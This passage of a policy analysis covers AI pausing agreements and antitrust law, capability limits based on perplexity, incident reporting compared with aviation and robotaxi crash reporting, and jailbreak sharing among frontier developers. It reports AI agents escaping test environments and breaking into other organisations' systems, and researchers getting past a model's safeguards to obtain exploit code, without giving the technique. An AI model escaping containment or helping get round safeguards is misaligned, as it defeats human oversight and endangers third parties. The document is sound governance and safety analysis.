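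An agreement must also define the work that stops. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address this problem for a general limit on the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. Their definition has to work even when companies try to relabel what they do. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but that would also restrict safety research, so they exempt some activities. They would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than exempt work that speeds up AI. An agreement that covers "similar models" or "related research" would need to define those terms just as carefully.

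Developers outside the scheme are a problem mainly for proposals to pause. A contract does not bind a company that refuses to sign it, and an American law may not bind a foreign developer. The company that carries on may also be the one that takes the fewest precautions. The early-warning proposal covers only the United States, and O'Brien and colleagues name China and the United Kingdom as the other priorities. But its defences do not depend on anyone else's cooperation, because a repaired flaw is useless to foreign and domestic attackers alike. For threats from abroad, O'Brien and colleagues suggest gathering intelligence, warning allies and tightening export controls.

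### When an exchange or a pause is unlawful

Coordinated pausing is effective because rivals promise to stop work together, but that promise also exposes the scheme to competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint decision to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

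Good intentions may not protect an AI pause from competition law. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites a case in which engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price was unsafe. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the competition laws. The case concerned prices, not dangerous research, so it does not settle how a court would view an AI pause. But even under the rule of reason, courts look for benefits to competition, and preventing a catastrophe does not clearly count as one.

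Felstead finds that the legal risk varies with the version of coordinated pausing:

- Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because the law requires an agreement and a company that stops by its own decision has not made one.
- A pausing agreement carries considerable risk, since the developers would contract with each other to curtail research and supply.
- A mutual auditor may not remove the problem, because one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Independent tests that leave no room for discretion would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason. Sports leagues have a similar argument, because rival teams must agree on rules before they can play at all.
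- A pause that the law requires does not violate competition law.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company can move from acting alone to making an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level general AI first. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but helping would presumably need the other company's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement could count as an illegal agreement to limit output.

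Exchanging safety information is much less risky. Felstead thinks joint testing and shared incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and the largest developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum. The risk comes from commercial details such as planned prices, release dates or customer data, which can help rivals coordinate even without a formal agreement. Safety reports can reveal such details by accident. For instance, competitors who learn that an unreleased model has failed a test can infer that its release will probably be late.

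Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating on safety even where the law would allow it. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation they permit. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", such as one for companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Felstead doubts that these zones' limits would suit frontier developers and proposes new guidelines written with AI safety in mind.

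A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer describes only the department's present intention, and state attorneys general and private parties could still sue.

Legislation would offer firmer protection, but it would have to mention pauses. A 1993 law on joint research guarantees the rule of reason for research ventures that companies set up by contract. It also lets ventures that notify the government limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the law excludes restrictions on supplying a product, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a pause. He suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific risk, last a limited time and are open to review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill,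 modelled on a 2015 law for cyber threats, that would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. The bill would help with reports, but its wording does not obviously extend to an agreement to stop work.

The government could also take part directly. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can consult companies about voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and those who carry them out may gain a legal defence against antitrust claims. Felstead leaves this route for further study. Such an agreement might suit a pause better than a private contract, since officials would help set its terms.

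The early-warning system largely avoids these difficulties because each developer reports to the government rather than to its rivals. For exchanges between companies, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a limited safe harbour. They note that in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. They add that information about a new AI capability may be more commercially sensitive.

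### Agreed limits on capability

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits in November 2026 as a common stopping point, with perplexity as the measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Both usually describe a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a vast collection of text.

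Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He also published OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

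In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and says that its pause in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

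This is close to coordinated pausing, but the trigger is a level that everyone knows in advance. Developers would not have to wait for a rival's failed test, and each could tell from its own measurements when it was approaching a limit. But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Alaga and Schuett at least proposed an outside tester to do the checking.

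The legal risk depends on how developers adopt the limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's idea as one companies could adopt individually, which resembles voluntary pausing. Altman and Brockman ask developers to agree, and a binding agreement would, on Felstead's analysis, carry much more risk. Separate commitments would be safer if there were no implied agreement behind them.

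Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his reply on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, offered to work on shared measures and released Anthropic's loss figures in return. He shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but has doubts about basing a limit on loss, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving problems and writing code.

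*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the models as equals despite this large difference in capability. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. While waiting under the limit, they could look for better training methods.

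Pachocki had already conceded that his measure ignores progress outside pretraining. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, he also acknowledged that companies are hard to compare, that the measure is only weakly connected to tests people can act on, and that it is uncertain how low perplexity can go. They add that companies could manipulate the number, since, for example, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score badly on ordinary text.

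Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a wider set of rules. Those rules would also have to include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as those in coordinated pausing, because such tests can detect what a model has learned after pretraining.

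## What older industries do with the reports they receive

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that 14 did not specify what the recipient would do after receiving a report. They looked to other industries for answers because those industries have had decades of practice handling reports.

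The study began with 22 candidate industries and kept nine that had well-documented public systems with more than one kind of reporter: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It used the literature to identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. Its cases are mostly American. It left out road vehicles, which is unfortunate because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies since 2021 to report crashes of automated vehicles, which are themselves AI products.

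The table uses the seven dimensions to compare NHTSA's order with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. Wei and Heim describe ASRS as the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

| Dimension | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Automated-vehicle crash order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other staff, to NASA | Named companies, to NHTSA |
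| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| How close the event came to harm | Anything a reporter thinks worth reporting, including near misses | Crashes only |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it removes the identifying details | Everyone, since NHTSA publishes the company's name |
| What follows a report | Alerts to those in authority and a public database | Publication, investigation and possibly a recall |

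### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems both help prevent future accidents (learning) and hold people responsible for past ones (accountability), because the two goals usually require opposite designs. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them, and an agency that has promised not to collect names can't easily penalise the people who report. A regulator may even prefer not to ask for reports if a large number would make its own record look bad.

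Wei and Heim therefore suggest several systems with one goal each. Aviation already works this way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and the law also requires airlines to report certain accidents and collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, which makes companies more willing to take part in its inquiries.

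Mandatory reporting to an enforcer can work too. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under these laws, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The study is some of the best evidence in the review because it measures effects on consumers as well as the number of reports.

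Wei and Heim classify what a recipient can do with a report into four responses: share the information with trusted parties, publish it, investigate, or take regulatory action such as a fine. Learning from an incident takes more than any one of these, because somebody has to find the cause, compare the event with others, change a product or procedure, and monitor whether the change worked. There are no agreed methods for classifying or investigating AI incidents, so a recipient would have to develop them while reports were arriving.

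### The case for near misses

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so an industry that studies only its accidents has few cases to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

Mandatory reporting usually covers severe events, such as deaths and serious injuries. Most systems for reporting near misses are voluntary, although Wei and Heim see no reason why they could not be mandatory. They find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

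These figures show that near misses are common, but not that reporting them prevents accidents. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. That should hold where the two have the same causes, but it is less clear for a kind of disaster that has never happened. If the same ratio applied to AI, a developer with ten harmful incidents a year could have 3,000 near misses to report, and the recipient would need a quick way to find the important ones.

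### NASA's aviation system

The FAA set up ASRS after the crash of TWA Flight 514, and operations began on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for the system but chose NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's reason, which was that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

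A report goes first to a safety analyst. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, the analysts include specialists in every branch of aviation. The analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter and keeps the relevant details of the event. NASA then codes the report and adds the account to a public database, where researchers and trainers can use it.

If a report points to a hazard that needs correcting, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to correct it. For example, if several pilots misread the same runway sign, NASA could alert whoever is responsible for the sign, but it could not order a new one. It also does not check whether the pilots' accounts are true. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* describes the system's mission as passing information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act.

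Reporters receive confidentiality and a limited immunity, under which the FAA cannot use a report to discipline the person who sent it. GAJSC (2026), a joint safety group of government and industry, reminds pilots that there are exceptions to this immunity. It also covers only the report, so the FAA can still investigate an event it hears about in another way. Safe harbours for AI developers raise the same question of how much to protect. Such protection seems to matter a great deal to professionals. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

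By April 2026 NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and had received over 2.3 million in all. It had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The other reports can still be useful, because many reports can describe one hazard and researchers can use reports that never led to an alert. An alert is only a warning, so the number of alerts does not measure how many hazards were removed.

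The design worked less well for American railways. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it and, like the FAA, had NASA run the programme, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the difference largely to industry support, which the FAA had sought by involving airlines and workers early. The railway programme had the same neutral recipient and a similar promise of confidentiality, so those features are evidently not enough on their own.

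### NHTSA's crash order

NHTSA can require companies to report crashes, and it can act on those reports. Its reporting order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under set conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

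The NHTSA notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) sets two deadlines for reporting crashes. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Lesser crashes of fully automated vehicles, such as those with more than $1,000 of property damage, go into a monthly report. The time limit runs from when the company hears an allegation of a crash, even an unconfirmed one, because NHTSA wants to hear while the evidence is fresh.

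A reporting deadline of hours is worth the burden on companies only if the recipient is ready to act within hours. Companies once had one day to report the worst crashes to NHTSA. The agency's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that they had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet this deadline, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a serious crash. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the formal report five days later, and that the agency opened an investigation on the day of the filing.

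As of May 2026, the order named 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 9,574 reports a year, including updates. Staff sort them by hand. NHTSA estimates that three quarters of the reports take 15 minutes to review and the rest take two hours on average. The total is about 6,600 hours a year, the work of three or four people, at a cost of roughly $708,000. The early-warning office that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for AI would have 15 staff for at most 1,000 reports. The difference is reasonable because most crash reports are simple, few people could assess a model's new hacking skills in 15 minutes, and NHTSA's figure leaves out the investigations that follow.

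NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with company names. Companies can ask it to withhold only three otherwise public fields: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Competitors can therefore read about each other's crashes, but they may not see the written account, which is probably the part they most want.

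### From crash reports to a recall

On 13 May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) cites 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and lists the crash reports by number so that anyone can look them up. In some of the crashes, robotaxis drove into gates and chains. NHTSA learned of incidents without a crash, such as robotaxis driving into oncoming lanes, from public sources because the order did not require Waymo to report them.

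Ten days later NHTSA asked Waymo for information, citing seven collisions with gates or chains, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more. It released improved software in November 2024 and had installed it on every vehicle by 26 December. Waymo filed a recall on 12 May 2025, one day short of a year after the investigation began. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions, none of which injured anyone.

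NHTSA closed the case in July 2025. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency cited this recall and a 2024 recall issued after a robotaxi hit a utility pole. By then the investigation had grown to 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to Asianet Newsable (2025).

The crash reports may not have led to the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified the problem and was updating its software when NHTSA stepped in. Waymo has an interest in saying this, but it may well be true. The recall did not change the software on the road, because every vehicle had received the update more than four months earlier. The reports clearly did let an outside agency see a pattern across separate crashes, ask for the rest of the evidence and put the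 defect on the public record.

A second case had a similar outcome. After reports that Zoox vehicles braked suddenly and caused rear-end collisions, NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the agency closed the case on 31 March 2025 with a recall covering an estimated 258 vehicles.

### What a crash-only rule misses

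In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus as children were getting off. It hit nobody, so the order did not require a report, and NHTSA learned of the incident from the media. The agency opened an investigation in October and considered earlier similar incidents very likely, given how many miles Waymo's vehicles drive (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

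Waymo filed a recall in December. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The software could classify the car as blocking a school bus and direct it to move on.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, to check whether the remedy had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the new software was on all its vehicles. This is a good reason to check, but it does not prove that the repair failed, because the fleet has grown and more people are looking for such incidents. Without this step, NHTSA would have had only Waymo's word that the problem was over, and many reporting schemes have no equivalent.

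NHTSA still does not want reports of near misses. In its May 2026 notice, it argued that requiring them would further burden companies, and that it had designed the order around the reports most useful in its investigations. The second argument is partly circular, since the agency cannot know how useful near-miss reports would be if it has never required them. The school bus case suggests that some would be very useful. A duty to report specific traffic violations, such as passing a stopped school bus, would burden companies much less than a duty to report every close call.

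### What the numbers cannot show

Neither system's reports are a random sample. People choose whether to write to NASA, and the immunity gives pilots a reason to do so when they may have broken a rule. Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. AIN (2025) describes a fall in violations reported to a different aviation programme. The organisers offered several explanations, including safer flying and better training, but warned that employees might be reporting less. AIN found reduced reporting more likely because reports to NASA had stayed high, at about 11,000 a month.

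Mandatory reports have gaps too. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor that relies on customer complaints. Companies do not have to report their fleet size or mileage, so the reports cannot show which system is safest. Ranking companies by number of crashes would penalise those with the biggest fleets and the best monitoring.

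Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents go unreported. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, partly because air traffic staff and others reported events that the main source had missed. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents inside the companies.

It is harder still to show that reporting saves lives. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and ASRS accounts for only some unknown part of the gain. Counting recalls does not solve the problem, because a large number could mean that oversight is working or that the product has many faults. Waymo has announced at least five recalls since June 2024. One in May 2026, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in a letter, covered 3,791 driving systems that might enter standing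 water. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes another, announced after robotaxis drove into closed construction zones. Wei and Heim do not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits, and they accept that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

ASRS protects reporters partly because so many people could have written any given report. A pilot who misheard an instruction is one of thousands who might have done so, but a report about a frontier model can come from only a handful of companies. ASRS also takes reports from individual workers, while most proposals for AI expect them from companies. A scheme closer to ASRS would let engineers and testers at AI developers report to a neutral body. Removing their names would give them some protection from the public,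 but their employer could often guess who had written. Some of the FAA's other programmes rely on labour unions as partners, and Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost no unions.

Pilots also have more in common with each other than AI developers do. They use the same airports and often the same aircraft, so a warning from one is immediately useful to the rest. AI models may share weaknesses too, but developers keep secret many of the details that a competitor would need to check its own model.

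The crash order is the better model in several ways. It applies to companies, is compulsory, and deals with software that changes often. NHTSA requires monthly rather than quarterly reports on lesser crashes, partly because companies can update vehicles remotely. The order's short list of what a company may call confidential would also be worth copying.

But a crash is much easier to recognise than an AI incident. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact, to spare companies subjective judgements. It can then compare their reports with police records, news stories and drivers' complaints. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions inside a company's own network leaves no physical evidence, and the only record may be in the company's logs. Vague reporting duties would make this worse. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers once exploited unclear NHTSA rules by denying that defects existed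 or were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied.

Another difficulty is that the model in a report may be obsolete before an investigation ends, much as Waymo's recall concerned software it had already replaced. The recipient would have to check whether the next model has the same fault. Repairs are also less certain, because a language model's behaviour is probabilistic and its developer often cannot patch a fault as it would an ordinary security flaw. The school bus query began almost a year after Waymo said it had finished the repair, which suggests that checking might take a long time.

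General-purpose models can cause harm in many industries at once, so no single existing regulator is the obvious recipient for reports about them. In American cybersecurity, where responsibility is also divided, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better precedent because it takes reports of events as different as chemical spills and railway accidents through one point of contact and passes each to the agency responsible. A similar office for AI could accept compulsory reports from companies and send them to regulators, but voluntary reports from individual staff would probably need a separate recipient with no power to punish.

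## Information sharing between rival developers

Since March 2025, six of the largest AI developers have been able to use the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other privately about dangers in their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's director told Congress that all six are party to a voluntary "side agreement" on sharing information (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

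Like NASA, which runs a reporting system for aviation, the Forum has no power to punish anyone. But NASA publishes the reports it receives, with names removed, while the Forum publishes almost nothing about what its members exchange.

### What the agreement covers

The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It presumably wouldn't cover a model that discriminates against job applicants. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) lists three categories of information within this scope.

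| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Faults that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, tampering with the data it learns from |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
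| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons development, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

The second category covers attacks on models but not attacks by them. That made sense in early 2025, but it fits poorly with the events of summer 2026, when several companies' agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A company could report such an escape as a flaw or as evidence of autonomy, or it could decide that neither description fitted and not report it.

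### How a warning reaches a competitor

Before the agreement, the Forum began more simply by arranging briefings on work its members were publishing, so that the right researchers at the other companies heard about it. This work included several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

The agreement allows members to share findings they do not publish. Suppose a company discovers that a certain way of wording questions gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Sharing is voluntary, so the company first decides whether to tell anyone. If it chooses to share the finding, it sends it through the Forum's confidential channel to other members, ideally to the teams that build safeguards.

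Recipients may use the finding only for the nine safety and security purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief. One is looking for weaknesses in the recipient's own systems, so a competitor could try the same wording on its own model. If the wording worked, the competitor could write similar questions and train its model to refuse them, or train a filter to block them. It could also add the questions to its tests for later models. Recipients may also profile attackers and improve their detection of misuse, so a company could search its logs for the wording or for traces of a known attacker. It could then close the accounts it found, although the brief does not mention banning accounts.

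These limits are meant to stop companies from using safety warnings to compete, but they would be hard to enforce. A company that learns a rival's unreleased model has become much better at finding software flaws would find it hard to ignore that when planning its own research.

In 2025 the Forum restricted the information to member companies. Its public documents do not specify whether a member may pass a warning on to a contractor, a customer or a government agency. They also do not specify how quickly members should send findings, whether the Forum checks them or removes the sender's name, or whether recipients must report how they responded. The full agreement is not public. One contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not establish how the Forum would enforce the agreement, "if at all".

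### The flow to government

The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, and its brief from the same month says the Forum is still exploring sharing with governments. For now, companies talk to officials directly. The brief suggests they might volunteer early red-teaming results or describe a new kind of threat.

Meserole told Congress that many developers already have channels for sharing information with the US government, including with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He urged lawmakers to strengthen them rather than build new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export law, and on when an agency might have to disclose what a company told it in confidence.

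Meserole's account of the new models' hacking skills weakens his case for relying on existing channels. He said the skills fit a trend going back nearly two years and should not have surprised anyone, but that policymakers had known little about the trend. By then, the Forum's members had had an agreement covering this kind of capability for more than a year. Whatever they told each other evidently did not do enough to prepare officials.

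### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives the fullest official account of the first year. Members shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. The Forum also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. This material is the most specific product of the exchange that the Forum has described, though it had not published the details as of February.

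The update does not name any company that sent or acted on a warning, or any flaw that was fixed. In May the Frontier Model Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example. Both statements may well be true, but they come from an organisation that its members support, and nobody outside can tell how large the improvements were.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to transfer the abilities of a large, expensive model to a smaller one. The technique is common and often legitimate, but the companies object when competitors use it in breach of their terms of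 service.

Pooling information is useful here because one company may see what is happening to another. As Just Security recounts, Microsoft's security researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people with alleged links to the Chinese developer DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Sharing such information could also improve safety, because distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole points out, and anyone can misuse the result if its developer releases it openly. But members also have a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their products, so their cooperation on distillation is weak evidence that they would share an embarrassing flaw. The Forum's May brief did not include the number of attempts the exchange had uncovered or the number of accounts members had closed.

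Cooperation had widened by September 2026, when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although two senators had proposed a narrow one. He did not describe any specific warning the companies had exchanged.

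The Frontier Model Forum's publications are a different kind of cooperation. Its *Publications* page lists eight issue briefs and five technical reports from between the signing of the agreement and the end of July 2026, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds, outside assessments and the security of AI agents. These offer general guidance, which may be useful, but they are not warnings about newly discovered flaws. For example, the Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explained the practice to the public in February 2026, while the exchange that Bloomberg reported in April was meant to help companies catch the people doing it.

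### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

The best-documented warning from one member to another seems to have bypassed the Forum. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards for general use. Within days, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

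Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him as well. (It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or because the government asked it to, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

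On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. It then imposed export controls that required official approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by ten that evening.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with Amazon and the government on a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public record shows the finding, sender, recipient and fix in this case, but none of these for any item in the Forum's own channel.

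Officials said the technique unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from a Chinese company outside the Forum), could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but others can check its claim by running the same requests on the other models.

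Neither Anthropic's account nor Herrera and Nolan's mentions the Forum. Amazon is an unusual rival, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and its cloud service offers Anthropic's models. A competitor without those ties might have had less reason to call. Anthropic's tests involved an OpenAI model, but there is no public sign that OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. OpenAI may have seen no need to, if the technique did produce only routine defensive work.

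### Deciding which warnings matter

A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first, and the dispute showed that in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to rank them. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July.

The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at 0.

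The first question makes the result depend on what everyone else has released. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, a developer that releases a powerful model with weak safeguards lowers the score of similar jailbreaks in other developers' models. This is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, since blocking one route achieves little if another is open, but it could also let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

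The Forum has since released its own version, with four very similar categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says that the Forum still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and that it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework covers only hacking, so members have no equivalent from the Forum for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons. It also does not specify how quickly a company must fix a serious jailbreak.

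### Developers outside the group

The Forum's six members do not include xAI, the maker of Grok, or any Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared eight companies in November 2025 and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, it described Chinese rules that require providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, but these were not designed for catastrophic risks. Z.ai also said it had 24-hour contacts with government agencies for risks such as biological and cyber threats. A Chinese developer may therefore be able to report a flaw to its own government but have no channel for discussing it with an American company that has found the same flaw.

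Open-weight models make this gap worse. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company that has released its model's weights can improve the next version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Such a company would benefit most from a warning before release, when a private exchange among other companies is least likely to include that company.

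Attackers can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. Even if members share a jailbreak and all fix it, determined attackers can still move to a model whose developer never heard about it.

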